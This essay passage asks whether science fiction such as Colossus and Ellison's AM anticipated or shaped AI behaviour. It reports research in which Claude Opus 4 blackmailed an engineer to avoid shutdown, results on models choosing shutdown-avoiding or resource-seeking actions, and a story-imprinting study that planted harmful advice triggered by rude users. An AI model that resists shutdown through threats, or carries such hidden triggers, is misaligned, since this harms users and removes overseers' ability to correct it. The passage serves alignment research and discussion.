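Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more general objection in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he brought up advanced AI, people often mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thought this was a mistake even if nobody believed the films. A storyteller has to choose one course of events and make it exciting, whereas a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and admit to not knowing. Details make a story more convincing, but each one makes it less likely to come true. People also use a vivid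 story as the starting point for their predictions and don't move far enough away from it.

The rule for updating beliefs on evidence shows why a novel tells us so little about the future:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(story | danger is real) / P(story | danger is not real).

Jones had good dramatic reasons to let Colossus win whether or not such machines would ever be dangerous. He was about as likely to write that ending either way, so reading the novel should barely change anyone's estimate of the odds that such machines would be dangerous.

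Yudkowsky's point about details applies well to *Colossus*. For its plot to come true, a government has to give a computer control of its missiles and make the handover irrevocable. An enemy has to do the same, the two computers have to join forces, and every attempt to disarm them has to fail. If each of these five things had a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3 percent (0.5^5). But someone could reject this sequence and still worry that people will give an AI some power they can't take back, and then regret it. That requires far fewer things to go wrong, so it could be much more likely than the plot.

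A story can still contain a good argument. Forbin's point that nobody can reverse the handover would be just as sound in a government report. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with the real Colossus machines at Bletchley Park, argued in 1965 that the first machine more intelligent than people would be the last invention they ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

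### Influence and resemblance

The fiction that played a part in early warnings about AI was older than these stories. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). Wiener liked to cite "The Monkey's Paw", a 1902 story in which wishes come true in horrible ways.

Jones published his novel after Turing, Wiener and Good had all given their warnings, so they may have influenced him, but the novel can't have prompted those warnings. Histories of AI safety usually go from these three to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and neither Colossus nor AM has an established place in those histories. Researchers who discuss Colossus, such as Pynadath, mostly use it to illustrate ideas they already had.

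AM has a similar relation to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user posted on Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong in 2010. In it, a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. Readers often compare it with AM because both involve a machine that tortures people. But the basilisk would punish people to give them a reason to help, while AM's captives could have done nothing to avoid their punishment. Some readers surely thought of Ellison when they heard about the basilisk, but that doesn't make him the source of the idea, which came out of arguments in decision theory.

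The film *WarGames* (1983), in which a defence computer nearly starts a nuclear war, had a documented influence on government policy. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David and asked his top general whether anyone could really break into the military's computers as happens in the film. The general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Reagan signed a directive on computer security the following year. Nobody seems to have traced a similar decision to *Colossus* or to Ellison's story.

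The name of Elon Musk's supercomputer is poor evidence of a link between the film and real AI. In September 2024 Musk announced that his company xAI had switched on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in Memphis. TechRadar's *xAI cluster is now the most powerful AI training system* noted that the cluster shares its name with the film's computer, but left open whether Musk intended the reference or just wanted a word for something enormous. In *The Mississippi Colossus*, Cardoso Llach expects historians of computing to think of the wartime codebreaking machine instead. xAI does not appear to have explained the name publicly, so the link to the film remains a guess.

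### Hatred and sudden awakening

Some AI researchers think that stories like Ellison's teach people to worry about the wrong things. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued that the main concern is that machines may become very good at making decisions while pursuing goals that don't match ours, not that they may develop "spooky emergent consciousness". Such a machine could be dangerous without being conscious or disliking anyone.

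AM is a clear example of what Russell criticised, because it suddenly becomes conscious and hates everyone. Someone who learned about AI from Ellison might look for signs of rage and trust a system that was polite. Colossus is a better guide in this respect, because it hates nobody and would be just as dangerous if it had no feelings. But it exceeds its designers' expectations within minutes of being switched on, which could encourage people to expect one dramatic moment when everything changes.

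It's hard to measure how much harm this does, because researchers can't raise a generation without films about evil computers and see what those people worry about. They can run a similar experiment on a language model by choosing its training text.

### Science fiction as training data

In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, models working as email assistants learned that an engineer was about to shut them down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's newest model, often threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model took the situation for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. The paper says these expectations "most likely" came from science fiction.

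They have some evidence for this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests the model was playing a character. The researchers also trained models on invented stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

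But Kutasov and colleagues didn't test whether removing the bad AIs from the training data would stop the blackmail. Good stories could help even if bad ones hadn't caused the problem. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas also nearly eliminated the misbehaviour, without any stories about AIs. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) therefore overstates what the research shows.

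If the explanation is right, it weakens the claim that science fiction writers foresaw how AI would behave. If a model blackmails people partly because it was trained on stories about scheming computers, its behaviour isn't independent evidence that the writers were right.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to the missing experiment. They trained small language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and varied only the training text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they kept the ordinary text and added about 1 percent of invented documents, which showed AIs in difficult situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

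The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action would always tempt an AI with goals of its own, for instance by helping it avoid shutdown or gain resources. Some scenarios resembled the invented documents, while others came from textbooks that they had not used to write any documents. Finally, the models went through post-training, in which developers teach a model to be a helpful and harmless assistant. The table gives the percentage of bad choices.

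| What the model read | Scenarios like the added documents | Textbook scenarios | Scenarios like the added documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 | 9 |

What a model reads about AI clearly affects what it does. But the filter removed far more than fiction. It looked for 32 fictional machines, including HAL 9000 and Skynet, and also caught documents that mentioned machine learning, neural networks or AI companies. The fall from 45 to 31 percent therefore doesn't show how much of the problem comes from novels and films, and how much from news reports or safety researchers' own essays.

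The documents about badly behaved AIs had a surprisingly small effect. The researchers added more than 5 billion tokens of them, as much text as over half a million copies of Ellison's story. Bad choices rose by six points on the scenarios that resembled those documents and not at all on the others. Ellison's story by itself can hardly make a noticeable difference to a model trained this way.

After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily remove behaviour that was common in a model's earlier training text. Timing matters too, because models given the bad examples only near the end of initial training still made bad choices 42 or 43 percent of the time after post-training. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers had the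 resources to train each version only once.

Stories also helped less in this study than in Anthropic's work. Tice and colleagues rewrote old novels to include a kindly AI, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn. This helped much less than documents that directly described how an AI should act in a crisis. Most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, and a small model may not be able to apply a fictional AI's behaviour to a question about its own shutdown. Anthropic used larger models and wrote stories that explained the AI's reasons, which may account for the difference.

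A small number of stories can have a large effect on a model if they come late enough in its training. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4.1, a finished model, extra training on 6,000 short stories about people helping each other. In 100 of the stories, the helper gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of conversations with rude users.

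The researchers also found that the model copied characters who resembled it, such as helpful ones, more than it copied dismissive ones. If that holds for fictional machines, Colossus may be a worse influence than AM. For much of the film, Colossus answers questions, explains itself and carries out what it takes to be its task, as an assistant does, whereas AM starves and mutilates people. But every character in the experiment was human, and a model might copy AM just because AM is a computer.

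These experiments use text that researchers wrote for the purpose, so they don't show how real novels have affected the models people use. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) acknowledges that the influence of stories is hard to separate from that of other writing and of later training.

Some early discussions proposed filtering stories about dangerous machines out of the data used to train models. *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a forum post, notes that Anthropic has concentrated on adding good examples instead. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked much better than filtering, which supports that choice. Many of their good examples describe an AI that considers the harmful action and decides against it, so a model doesn't have to be ignorant of bad behaviour to avoid it.

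Sermanet and Majumdar also used the bad examples. They generated rules of conduct from the decisions in the 824 works in their study and gave the rules to a model, which then judged what a fictional machine should do. The share of its answers that agreed with human values rose from 79.4 to 95.8 percent. With prompts designed to make the model behave badly, the share rose from 23.3 to 92.3 percent.
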